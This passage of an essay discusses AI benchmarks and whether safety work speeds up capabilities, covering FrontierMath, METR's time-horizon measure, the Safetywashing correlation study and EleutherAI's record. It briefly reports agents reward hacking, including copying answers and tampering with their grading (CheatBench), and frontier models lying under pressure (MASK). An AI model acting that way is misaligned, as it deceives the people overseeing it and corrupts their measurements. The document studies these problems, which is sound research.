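OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems that a professional might give to a very gifted graduate student. Each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, so models couldn't guess it and graders didn't have to read a proof.

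Epoch thought some of these problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". These were the best scores:

| Date | System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (launch) | Best model at the time | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Best model at the time | about 10% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable | about 90% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

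The last score is on a revised version of the problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

These results make OpenAI's special access look less important than it did in early 2025. Google and Anthropic made much the same progress without owning the problems or having a copy of them. The table can't show whether all three companies worked harder on mathematics because FrontierMath existed. They had other reasons to, including the value of checkable problems for training reasoning models.

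The speed of the rise weakens one argument for such tests, which is that they give people a lasting measure of progress, as Epoch had hoped. A policymaker who heard in the autumn of 2025 that models solved a tenth of these problems had less than a year before models solved nearly all of them.

### METR's tests of research and task length

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is more clearly a safety organisation. It develops ways to assess catastrophic risks from what AI systems can do on their own, to help people make good decisions about developing these systems. It pays particular attention to AI agents that could do AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that if agents automate this work, they might compress many years of progress into months.

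In November 2024 METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

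METR then combined RE-Bench with other tasks to produce a single measure of progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on each task and ran AI models on the same ones. For each model they fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task 20% of the time.

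GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and GPT-4's was four minutes. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. To reach a working month, about 167 hours, o3's horizon would have to double six and a half times, which would take just under four years at the seven-month rate.

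*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes the 228 tasks METR now uses. It finds that the time a person needs for a task is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but the relationship departs from a straight line for tasks that take two to 30 minutes. Time horizons also describe software work under test conditions, so a company can't assume that an agent with a one-month horizon could replace an employee for a month.

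### Christiano's case for publishing

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano then headed. In July 2023, at the team's request, he explained in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* why he wanted the team to publish more, including test tasks, results and even small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

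Christiano accepted that such information could attract investment and help researchers improve their systems. But he made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, and thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. For example, a developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, or wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react mainly to what AI can visibly do.

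His most useful argument is that a published test mostly informs people who don't build language models, since those who build them every day already have a good sense of their abilities. The people pushing hardest for faster progress also need the least convincing. They were already running short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed up progress less than before.

He also doubted that knowing more about capabilities leads to many new ideas. He wrote that people came up with chain-of-thought prompting independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. If so, EleutherAI's silence made little difference. He attributed the technique's slow spread partly to limited access to GPT-3.

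Part of the case has become less convincing. Christiano thought agents were an unusually safe kind of AI because they work through steps that people can read and judge. He thought they might become as useful as humans before they showed serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, a test of how often agents find hidden answers, copy other agents' work or tamper with their grading. Developers now train many agents directly to earn high rewards, which is the kind of training Christiano hoped they would rely on less. His expectations about safety were part of why he was relaxed about accelerating agents, but his argument that outsiders need information doesn't depend on them.

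Open Philanthropy acted on similar reasoning a few months later by offering grants for benchmarks of AI agents. *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting* says the aim was to help researchers with very different starting views agree on whether extreme capabilities and risks are plausible soon. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, expected it to shorten timelines but thought it worthwhile. She first asked 47 senior people working on AI risk what they thought. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea.

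This shows broad support among the people she asked, though the survey wasn't anonymous and came from an influential funder. One of the four undecided, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that tests might give a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous capability.

### Steiner's question

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, later asked in an online discussion how capabilities benchmarks count as safety work. He said that knowing how well models do machine learning research was not much use in his own work, and that he couldn't see what a legislator would do with the information. But someone building an AI to do that research, he argued, would clearly want a test that showed where the AI needed to improve.

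The main answer was that a government that wants to restrict AI when it reaches a certain level needs some way to tell when that has happened. Many politicians also doubt that AI will matter much, and might agree now to a rule that takes effect only if a model passes a particular test. One participant suggested asking politicians which result would change their minds. Another replied that politicians aren't very good at predicting this.

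Others argued that companies already have internal benchmarks, so a public one lets society learn what they know without helping the companies much. Safety researchers could also use a test of AI research ability to judge when they might hand some of their own work to AI.

Steiner saw the point of tests for biological weapons knowledge. Companies have little commercial reason to improve a model's knowledge of that kind, and they can use the results to make their products safer. But tests of programming or research skill measure abilities that companies very much want to improve. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast episode with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, the host describes AI companies as aggressively trying to automate their own research. That makes a warning more urgent, but it also means that the companies METR is warning about have the most use for the test.

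One participant agreed that doubters need convincing but noted that some of them control money, so a benchmark that persuades a sceptic to take AI seriously may also persuade him to invest in it. Another brought up Connor Leahy, who by then was arguing that AI companies use the makers of such tests much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers, to create confusion and delay a conclusion.

The thresholds argument is sound when a test is tied to an actual decision. Otherwise, the test's value depends on whether the people it informs will act sensibly, and Steiner had good reason to ask who those people were.

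### Who used the graph

*measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who had written one of METR's tasks, looks at who has used the time-horizon graph. Safety researchers use it to plan their work, but the venture capital firm Sequoia also cited it in January 2026, writing that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. The New York Times reported that both enthusiasts and worriers had seized on the graph. The essay concludes that the graph probably increases the risk from AI, and its author is now less proud of having contributed a task.

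Sequoia's article is better evidence of spillover through publicity than anything available for MMLU. It shows that important investors read METR's work and recommended acting on it, but not that they would have invested less without it. By 2026 they could also see how much companies were paying for agents.

The essay also compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation about the growth of computer chips that the industry came to treat as a schedule. A reply pointed out that METR published the graph in March 2025, after companies had released many of the models on it. The graph can't have caused a trend that had run since 2019, although it could have influenced what companies did afterwards.

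### Private questions, limited access and disclosure

Keeping questions private mainly protects the accuracy of the scores. Phan and colleagues published the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam but held others back, so they can check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public ones. Epoch keeps almost all of FrontierMath private, and Our World in Data notes that only 12 problems are public, mostly so that researchers can see how the test works. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, as FutureHouse did by reading the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

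Limiting access reduces spillover more, because it controls how often a developer can run the test. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes one such test of Google's system in May 2026. Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. Google got only one score, which is little help in choosing between hundreds of experimental versions. The arrangement still relied on trust, because the problems passed through Google's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, had its own copy of most of the problems and could run them as often as it liked.

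Disclosing funders doesn't slow AI development, but it lets contributors decide whom to work for. After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Commenters asked for legally binding commitments. When they asked about Epoch's next benchmark, which tests computer use, an employee guessed that it would stay entirely private but declined to promise this on Epoch's behalf.

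None of these measures would have kept METR's graph from Sequoia, because investors only need the results. METR could have withheld the results too, but then it couldn't have warned anyone else.

In 2026 Epoch tried using unsolved problems, which had no solutions to leak. Yang-Hui He writes that 500 mathematicians and physicists met in five cities that May to propose problems, and Epoch accepted about fifty. By autumn, AI had solved five on its own, and people working with AI had solved another five, including one referees had classed in advance as a breakthrough.

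## The proposed rule that safety research should not raise general capabilities

Dan Hendrycks helped write two of the best-known tests of general capability, and he also proposed one of the strictest rules against safety research that raises capabilities. In a series of online posts in 2022, he and Thomas Woodside argued that researchers should judge a safety project by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities. By this standard, a project that helps safety a little is not good enough if it helps capabilities just as much. Hendrycks and Mazeika made the same case in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the paper that defines capabilities externalities.

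Under the moderate version of the proposed rule, researchers should improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and under the strict version they should avoid raising general capabilities at all. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has committed only to a narrower rule, that it will not make models safer by making them more capable. That rule may still allow a method that improves safety in another way and incidentally makes the model more capable.

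### Why helping safety is not enough

Hendrycks and Mazeika start from the view that greater capability can help or harm safety. They compare this with people, who can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. Companies are already working hard to make models more capable, so a safety researcher who does the same adds little.

Their main example is anomaly detection, in which a system detects inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. Image classifiers that did better on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also tended to be better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore report progress in anomaly detection just by building a better classifier.

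But Hendrycks and Woodside noted that if the trend continued, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would reach only about 88%, getting roughly one comparison in eight wrong. Some detection methods beat the trend without making the classifier more accurate, and Hendrycks and Woodside wanted this kind of progress from safety researchers.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety score and how much it changes scores that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Cautious researchers would look for methods that leave the capability scores roughly unchanged.

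Several popular safety goals do badly by this standard. Training a model on people's preferences among its answers makes it more capable, because people prefer smarter answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about summaries or computer code. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly worried that teaching AI systems to cooperate by training them on games in which everyone can gain might mostly improve their planning.

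Hendrycks and Woodside split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. An honest model reports what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. They counted accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals, so they advised researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

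### The exceptions they allowed

Hendrycks and Woodside did not want researchers to make models less capable, because developers would probably refuse to use the result. They also accepted that safety has commercial value, since companies are more likely to release a system that seems safe. They considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. Anyone who wanted to avoid it completely would also have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, because such discussion attracts attention and perhaps investment.

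Hendrycks and Mazeika allowed for a larger exception. If safety research one day became impossible without raising capabilities, researchers would have more reason to accept the increase. In 2022, they didn't think the field had reached that point. They said there were plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers could let the rest of the field build stronger models and then study those.

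They also rejected the idea that an organisation with good motives should race to build powerful AI first. They doubted that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and argued that even if someone could, the money might reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

Most of this is reasonable advice for choosing a project. It is less useful for judging whether finished work did more for safety than for capabilities. The main evidence in 2022 was a graph of image classifiers, but researchers at CAIS and several universities later ran a much larger comparison on language models.

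### Measuring general capability with one number

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether tests that claim to measure safety mostly measure general capability. The title is their word for presenting a capabilities gain as safety progress. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a "safety" test, and advertise it as safer even though nobody worked specifically on its safety.

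The method has four steps:

1. Ren and colleagues collected scores for 24 base models, which have only been through pretraining or similar training, and 22 chat or instruction-following models. They used 14 capabilities tests, including MMLU and MATH, and analysed the two groups separately.
2. They put the tests on a common scale. If sᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j, they subtracted the average score on that test and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary: zᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − meanⱼ) / SDⱼ.
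3. They combined each model's 14 results into a single capabilities score, gᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼzᵢⱼ, where vⱼ is the weight given to test j.
4. They ran the same models on a safety test and calculated how closely the ranking by safety matched the ranking by g.

The weights in the third step come from a table, C, of the correlations between every pair of capabilities tests. Ren and colleagues solved Cv = λv and took the solution with the largest λ. This gives the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. Tests that correlate strongly with many others get more weight.

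λ divided by the number of tests gives the share of the variation that this average explains. If all 14 tests ranked the models identically, λ would be 14 and the share would be 100%. If the tests had nothing to do with one another, λ would be 1 and the share about 7%. The actual share was 72% for base models and 71% for chat models, so λ was about 10. One number therefore told Ren and colleagues most of what the 14 tests could tell them about a model.

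The number was also closely related to the computing power used for training, with a correlation of 0.96.

The fourth step uses Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw scores. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank on capabilities and its rank on safety. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σdᵢ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

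### Which safety tests followed capabilities

Ren and colleagues arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models did better on the safety test, and a negative one means they did worse. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Test | What counts as safer | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common falsehoods | 0.83 |
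| ETHICS (average) | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 0.80 |
| AdvDemonstration | Coping with misleading examples in the prompt | 0.75 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Seeking less power in text adventure games | 0.46 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench (cybercrime) | Refusing direct requests for help | −0.07 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.73 |
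| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −0.87 |

A summary of the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reported that about half of the safety tests correlated highly with general capabilities. In another version of the paper, Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 0.815 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. ETHICS thus ranked models in almost the same order as an ordinary capabilities test would.

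That version also covered two tests of how much people like a model's answers, which researchers often used to measure alignment. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. These results support Hendrycks's earlier claim that people prefer smarter models.

The ETHICS result is more awkward for him, because he was the test's first author and he and Woodside had recommended teaching ethics to models as a way to avoid raising capabilities. Models had evidently learned a lot about ordinary moral judgements from pretraining alone.

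WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that EleutherAI later used for Deep Ignorance, correlates strongly with general capabilities, but in the opposite direction. More capable models know more biology, including the dangerous parts. Removing this knowledge without harming the rest of the model is therefore a safety improvement that scaling alone would not produce.

The correlation between capability and safety also depended on the type of training. More capable base models tended to give more harmful answers to direct requests on HarmBench, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.54 depending on the subject. Among chat models, the correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.24. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.25 among base models but 0.55 among chat models, so more capable chat models tended to refuse more. Developers had trained the chat models to behave like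 assistants, which often includes refusing harmful requests.

Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety tests have a low correlation with capabilities, because such tests cover problems that scaling won't solve. But they wanted new safety methods to raise the correlation, so that models become safer as they become more capable. They praised reinforcement learning from human feedback for raising the correlation for toxic language.

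This does not fit neatly with the 2022 rule, because Hendrycks and Mazeika had used the same family of methods as an example of safety work that raises capabilities. Such a method might make the current model smarter and also make a later, smarter model less toxic. Researchers who follow the strict rule would reject it for raising capabilities, but the 2024 study gives them a reason to value its effect on toxicity.

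### What the correlations leave open

The study shows that capable models tend to do well on certain safety tests, but not that working on those tests makes models more capable. A researcher could train a model on thousands of moral judgements and raise its ETHICS score without improving its mathematics. A high correlation is therefore better evidence that the researcher is wasting effort than that the work raises capabilities, because a bigger model would have reached the same score anyway. To find out whether a method raises capabilities, someone has to measure them with and without it, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends.

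The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 22 models. A measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The range for ETHICS is narrower, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9. These ranges assume the models are independent, but some came from the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of models and tests.

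The range of models also matters. The study's models ranged from half a billion weights to well over a hundred billion, and across that range general capability will largely determine scores on many tests. Two frontier models released in the same month may be almost equally capable but differ a lot in honesty, so a test that was mostly redundant in 2024 could help people choose between them.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't by itself make a safety test good. Ren and colleagues note that a test with too few questions can have a low correlation simply because it can't detect small improvements. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings.

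CAIS followed up on the truthfulness problem in March 2025 with MASK, a test that Ren also worked on. Unlike TruthfulQA, which doesn't distinguish a model that lies from one that is mistaken, MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy and checks whether a model lies under pressure. CAIS reported that larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest. Most frontier models scored high on older truthfulness tests but still showed a substantial tendency to lie when pressed.

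This is good evidence for splitting truthfulness into parts. If researchers had kept treating TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, they might have concluded that scaling was solving the problem. MASK also gives researchers a problem that companies won't fix merely by training larger models. CAIS reported that fairly simple changes to a model's internal processing could improve its honesty.

### Christiano's objection

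Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a very different view in a January 2023 interview (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). He said that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", although people talk about them as separate directions, and that progress on each had helped with the other.

Paul Christiano, who had defended publishing information about what models can do, disagreed with Altman in an online discussion of the interview. He thought the important question was how safe AI systems will be once they can kill people. In his view, making today's weaker systems smarter sooner doesn't help with that, because they were never going to kill anyone.

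But Christiano also rejected the strict version of Hendrycks's rule. Avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would, he argued, mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He suggested judging a project by

safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is how much safety progress would be needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. Suppose the same amount of labour could produce either 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, or 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities. The first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better unless X is more than 9. Researchers who follow the strict rule would choose the second project whatever X is.

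Hendrycks replied that the ratio is the right standard for judging results but a poor guide for people choosing what to work on, because they have strong incentives to build more capable models and can easily persuade themselves that the safety benefits are worth it. He thought a large field needed the simpler aim of measurably avoiding capabilities gains. He also said enough topics fit this aim, including anomaly detection, most work on making models hard to fool, and the search for hidden harmful behaviour.

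He gave ChatGPT as his example of what could go wrong. OpenAI's alignment team had used human feedback to train models to follow instructions, which he thought made ChatGPT arrive much sooner. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed the excitement on OpenAI releasing it free to anyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and kept it for research, even though a public demonstration would have helped the company raise money.

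Another critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, mostly because of human feedback. Christiano answered that people had been underestimating language models and would probably have realized this by the time GPT-4 came out, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he is right, the alignment team's work brought the rush of investment forward by only a few months, but neither side could test this.

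### Usefulness and general capability

Some of the disagreement was about what "capabilities" means. Christiano pointed out that unreliable models are hard to sell, so any work that makes them reliable in practice also makes them more valuable. He said the same about honesty, because companies such as Google were reluctant to release systems that confidently made false statements.

Hendrycks answered that commercial value is different from general capabilities, by which he meant broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning, prediction and efficient learning. He agreed that work on truthfulness could raise these, since truthfulness includes accuracy, but he did not think this was true of recent work on honesty, since reporting beliefs faithfully does not make them more accurate.

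I think that distinction would be easier to defend if investors cared about it. If honest models sell better, companies earn more and can afford to train larger models. Hendrycks thought this indirect effect was very small, while Christiano thought people exaggerated all such effects.

They also disagreed about interpretability. Hendrycks could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it. Another participant expected that to change and cited a December 2022 paper that borrowed a test from interpretability research to design an alternative to the transformer. That design was a forerunner of Mamba, which somewhat strengthens the example, although no one has shown that the borrowed test was essential.

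### How much delay the rule would buy

Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Another 10% working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. With a 1% speed-up, progress that would have taken ten years would take about five weeks less.

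These guesses are about accidental spillover from ordinary safety research, but Christiano thought safety-minded people had caused most of their acceleration by deliberately scaling up models, especially GPT-3. He had more sympathy for a rule against that, because building bigger models to study their dangers sooner causes more acceleration. Researchers could also often do the same work later, when other people have built such models anyway.

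A five-week delay might still be valuable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* bases its basic case for delay on the time that safety work takes at every stage of AI development, even if AI systems do most of the research, because they need time too. The strict rule makes more sense for someone who expects the last few weeks to matter a great deal, provided the delay comes then and not years earlier.

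Christiano has the better argument against a complete ban, since a ban would exclude even a very large safety gain that came with a tiny increase in capabilities. Hendrycks's worry about self-deception is also reasonable, but it supports publishing both measurements at least as well as it supports the ban. Other people could then apply their own value of X, so a research team would not be the only judge of its own work.

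### A benchmark: Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed their two measurements for new methods. The measurements are harder to apply to a shared tool, even one that CAIS made.

CAIS released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, several years after Hendrycks proposed the rule. Running a model on the exam doesn't change the model, so the exam has no direct effect on safety or capabilities. CAIS openly labels it a capability benchmark, so releasing it isn't safetywashing.

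That has very little bearing on whether making the exam was a good idea. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends creating benchmarks because they make goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". If a benchmark can do this for anomaly detection, it can presumably do it for expert knowledge too. Hendrycks can't easily rely on this effect when he promotes safety benchmarks and ignore it when CAIS releases a capabilities benchmark.

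To defend the exam, CAIS must also argue that the information it provides helps people reduce risk more than it helps developers build stronger models. Ren and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that tests whose scores correlate with general capabilities are still worth running, because people need to know which dangerous abilities emerge with scale. The correlations in their study don't measure the value of that information, so they can't settle the question.

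### A dataset: the Pile

At least one of the two measurements is available for the Pile. Gao and colleagues compared it with other datasets and found that it improved models' predictions of code and mathematics, but they didn't report a matching gain in safety. The Pile looks like a capabilities project under either version of the rule, and its makers described it as one.

But the experiment leaves out most of what people did with the dataset. The studies of memorisation and arithmetic didn't make models trained on the Pile safer, so a before-and-after safety score would miss them. The experiment also can't show what AI21 or Microsoft would have used instead, so it can't show how much the Pile sped them up.

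A defender of the Pile therefore has to argue that people who study training data gained more from having the Pile than companies gained from training on it, after allowing for the substitutes each group had. This could be true even though the Pile clearly raises capabilities in a laboratory test.

### An open model: GPT-J

The right baseline for GPT-J is unclear. It was less capable than the largest GPT-3, so its release did not raise the best available capabilities, but it considerably raised the capabilities available to a student who had no large model to run. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a new model with an earlier one, which works when the same developer has both. They don't say whose earlier model should be the baseline when thousands of people download the new one.

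Their advice to let others build the models and then study them has another problem, which is that researchers may not have access to those models. OpenAI had already built GPT-3, but interpretability researchers couldn't examine its weights. Waiting would have helped them only if someone eventually published the weights of a similar model. EleutherAI's defence is based on that need for access, which the rule doesn't account for.

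One part of GPT-J, the faster layer layout that Google adopted for PaLM, does break both versions of the rule. The layout counts as a capabilities gain because efficiency is on Hendrycks and Woodside's list of general capabilities, and it had no obvious safety benefit. But EleutherAI could not have released the weights and kept the layout secret, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its layers fit together.

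Christiano's formula can be extended to cases like this by adding up the effects on everyone who uses a tool:

net effect = Σᵤ (safety progressᵤ − X × accelerationᵤ)

Each term compares what user u did with what that user would have done without the tool. For a new training method that only its inventors have tried, the sum has one term, and they can estimate much of it with an experiment. For GPT-J, the sum includes terms for Meng's work on how models store facts, NovelAI's story-writing service, Google's faster training, and a great many people who never said how they used the model.

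## Attempts to judge EleutherAI's net effect

Nobody knows enough to do that calculation for everyone who used EleutherAI's work, but in 2022 the interviewer who had asked Leahy about the group's record tried a much shorter version for EleutherAI as a whole. He had talked to Leahy for three hours and also spent hours with one of GPT-J's developers. He posted his figures in the comments below the interview because he thought numbers would be more useful than an argument about people's motives.

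### An estimate in units of the GPT-3 paper

The interviewer scored each item relative to the harm that OpenAI did by publishing the GPT-3 paper. A score of −1 means as much harm as the paper did, and a score of 1 means enough good to cancel out that harm. For each item, he gave a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true score.

| Item | 80% range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
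| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Later open models built with the same infrastructure | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Getting researchers interested in bigger models | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
| Getting machine learning researchers interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Getting alignment researchers interested in present-day AI methods | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
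| Creating a place where both groups talk and alignment has high status | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |

He added up the lower ends and the upper ends separately, got a total between −1 and 3.275, and concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". He admitted that probabilities don't really work this way.

Adding the ends is right only if all the errors go in the same direction. For the total to be as low as −1, the Pile, GPT-J and the later models must all have done as much harm as he feared, and every benefit must also be at the bottom of its range. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. Let mᵢ be the midpoint of item i and hᵢ half the width of its range. For independent errors that follow a bell curve,

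midpoint of the total = Σmᵢ ≈ 1.14

half-width of the total = √(Σhᵢ²) ≈ 0.84

This gives a range of about 0.3 to 2.0, which is entirely positive. But the errors in the four benefits are probably related, because all four depend on how much good extra alignment research does compared with the harm of the GPT-3 paper. Someone who thinks most alignment research is useless would lower all of them at once. The answer changes quite a lot with the assumption:

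| Assumption about the errors | 80% range for the total | Chance of net harm |
|---|---|---|
| All eight move together | −1.0 to 3.3 | 25% |
| The four benefits move together and the rest are independent | −0.2 to 2.5 | 14% |
| All eight are independent | 0.3 to 2.0 | 4% |

The middle assumption seems the most realistic. The percentages follow from the interviewer's guesses, so they are no more reliable than those guesses.

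### Where the positive total comes from

The Pile and GPT-J together have a midpoint of −0.35, and adding the later open models brings the total for the artifacts to −0.9. The overall estimate is positive only because of EleutherAI's effect on people's careers and interests, so it doesn't support the claim that releasing the artifacts was good in itself. Someone could accept every number and still think EleutherAI should have run a chat server with good reading groups and released nothing. The obvious reply is that the models brought people to the server.

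Some of the benefits also overlap. A place where alignment has high status is valuable mainly because it gets researchers interested in alignment, which has its own line in the table. A core member who moves into alignment work may also be one of those researchers. Removing the line for the place lowers the midpoint of the total from 1.14 to 0.56, and removing the line for interested researchers as well lowers the total to about zero. Removing both probably understates the benefits, since the careers of a few core members don't account for everyone else the group influenced, but the total depends heavily on whether each benefit is counted only once.

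The harms are no more certain. Leahy repeated in the interview that 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper. Taken literally, this leaves about 0.01 units for everything that followed, but the interviewer's estimate for the Pile alone was 10 to 40 times that. Cottier's best guess that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months allows another rough check. If one unit equals those six months, the interviewer's range for the Pile is 18 days to ten weeks. A free dataset might well have saved a follower a few weeks, but there is little sign that it moved the leaders forward by that much, so the interviewer probably overestimated the Pile's harm.

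He was probably also too pessimistic about later models, the largest harm on his list. Most of the models EleutherAI has released since then have been smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B and meant for research. Putting that harm at the mild end of its range would raise the total to about 1.6. However, other developers have used EleutherAI's training code, and it isn't clear how many of their models he meant to include.

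### Image generation and Stability AI

The list leaves out EleutherAI's work on images, which is central to the opposite verdict in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). Its two anonymous writers, one a technical safety researcher, concluded that EleutherAI had "mostly failed at its goals of AI safety" and had sped up capabilities by helping to create Stability AI and its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

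EleutherAI's members were good at this kind of capabilities work. In July 2021 OpenAI released some image models. By EleutherAI's account, OpenAI considered them safe to publish because they could draw only a fixed set of categories. Six days later, a member of EleutherAI had found a way to make them draw almost anything. The method steered the image model towards whatever the user typed by using CLIP, another OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. The pictures were worse than those from the best private system, but the method didn't require spending millions of dollars to train such a system, and people could use it through a web browser.

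Stability AI hired most of the members who had experience with these models. According to the anonymous critics, its founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active on EleutherAI's server and recruited much of his first team there. The company raised $100 million and credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque said in 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities people at Stability AI and the alignment people at Conjecture.

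EleutherAI's role in the emergence of Stability AI counts as a harm, but the size of that harm is hard to judge. The critics did not think Stability AI had made much progress on algorithms, so they mainly worried that another ambitious company would intensify competition and make a pause harder to enforce. They did not estimate how long a similar company would have taken to appear without EleutherAI. Image generators also do less than language models to bring general-purpose AI closer, although they may excite investors just as much.

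Stability AI's money helped safety research too. EleutherAI was close to collapse in mid-2022, and it says the company's support was critical to its recovery. After recovering, the group produced Pythia and most of its interpretability research. The critics also acknowledged that EleutherAI's models had enabled valuable safety work elsewhere, including in Jacob Steinhardt's lab.

According to the critics, Hendrycks and others had privately warned EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. The interviewer described much the same problem in the group's defence, asking what the leaders could have done once volunteers had worked for months on an open model, short of deleting the server or telling everyone not to publish. One commenter replied that this kind of momentum is a general way people end up contributing to catastrophic risks. This is a good point, because if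 the leaders could not realistically have stopped a release, the decision to start the project is the one that most needs defending, and they made it before they had much idea how large the project would become.

### Two funding decisions

Two funders that try to reduce AI risk had to judge EleutherAI with limited information. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, turned down an application from Leahy. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an online conversation with OliviaJ, habryka recalled that the fund did so because EleutherAI's work mostly looked like capabilities research. The fund told Leahy that it would be quite interested in supporting alignment research by some of the same people.

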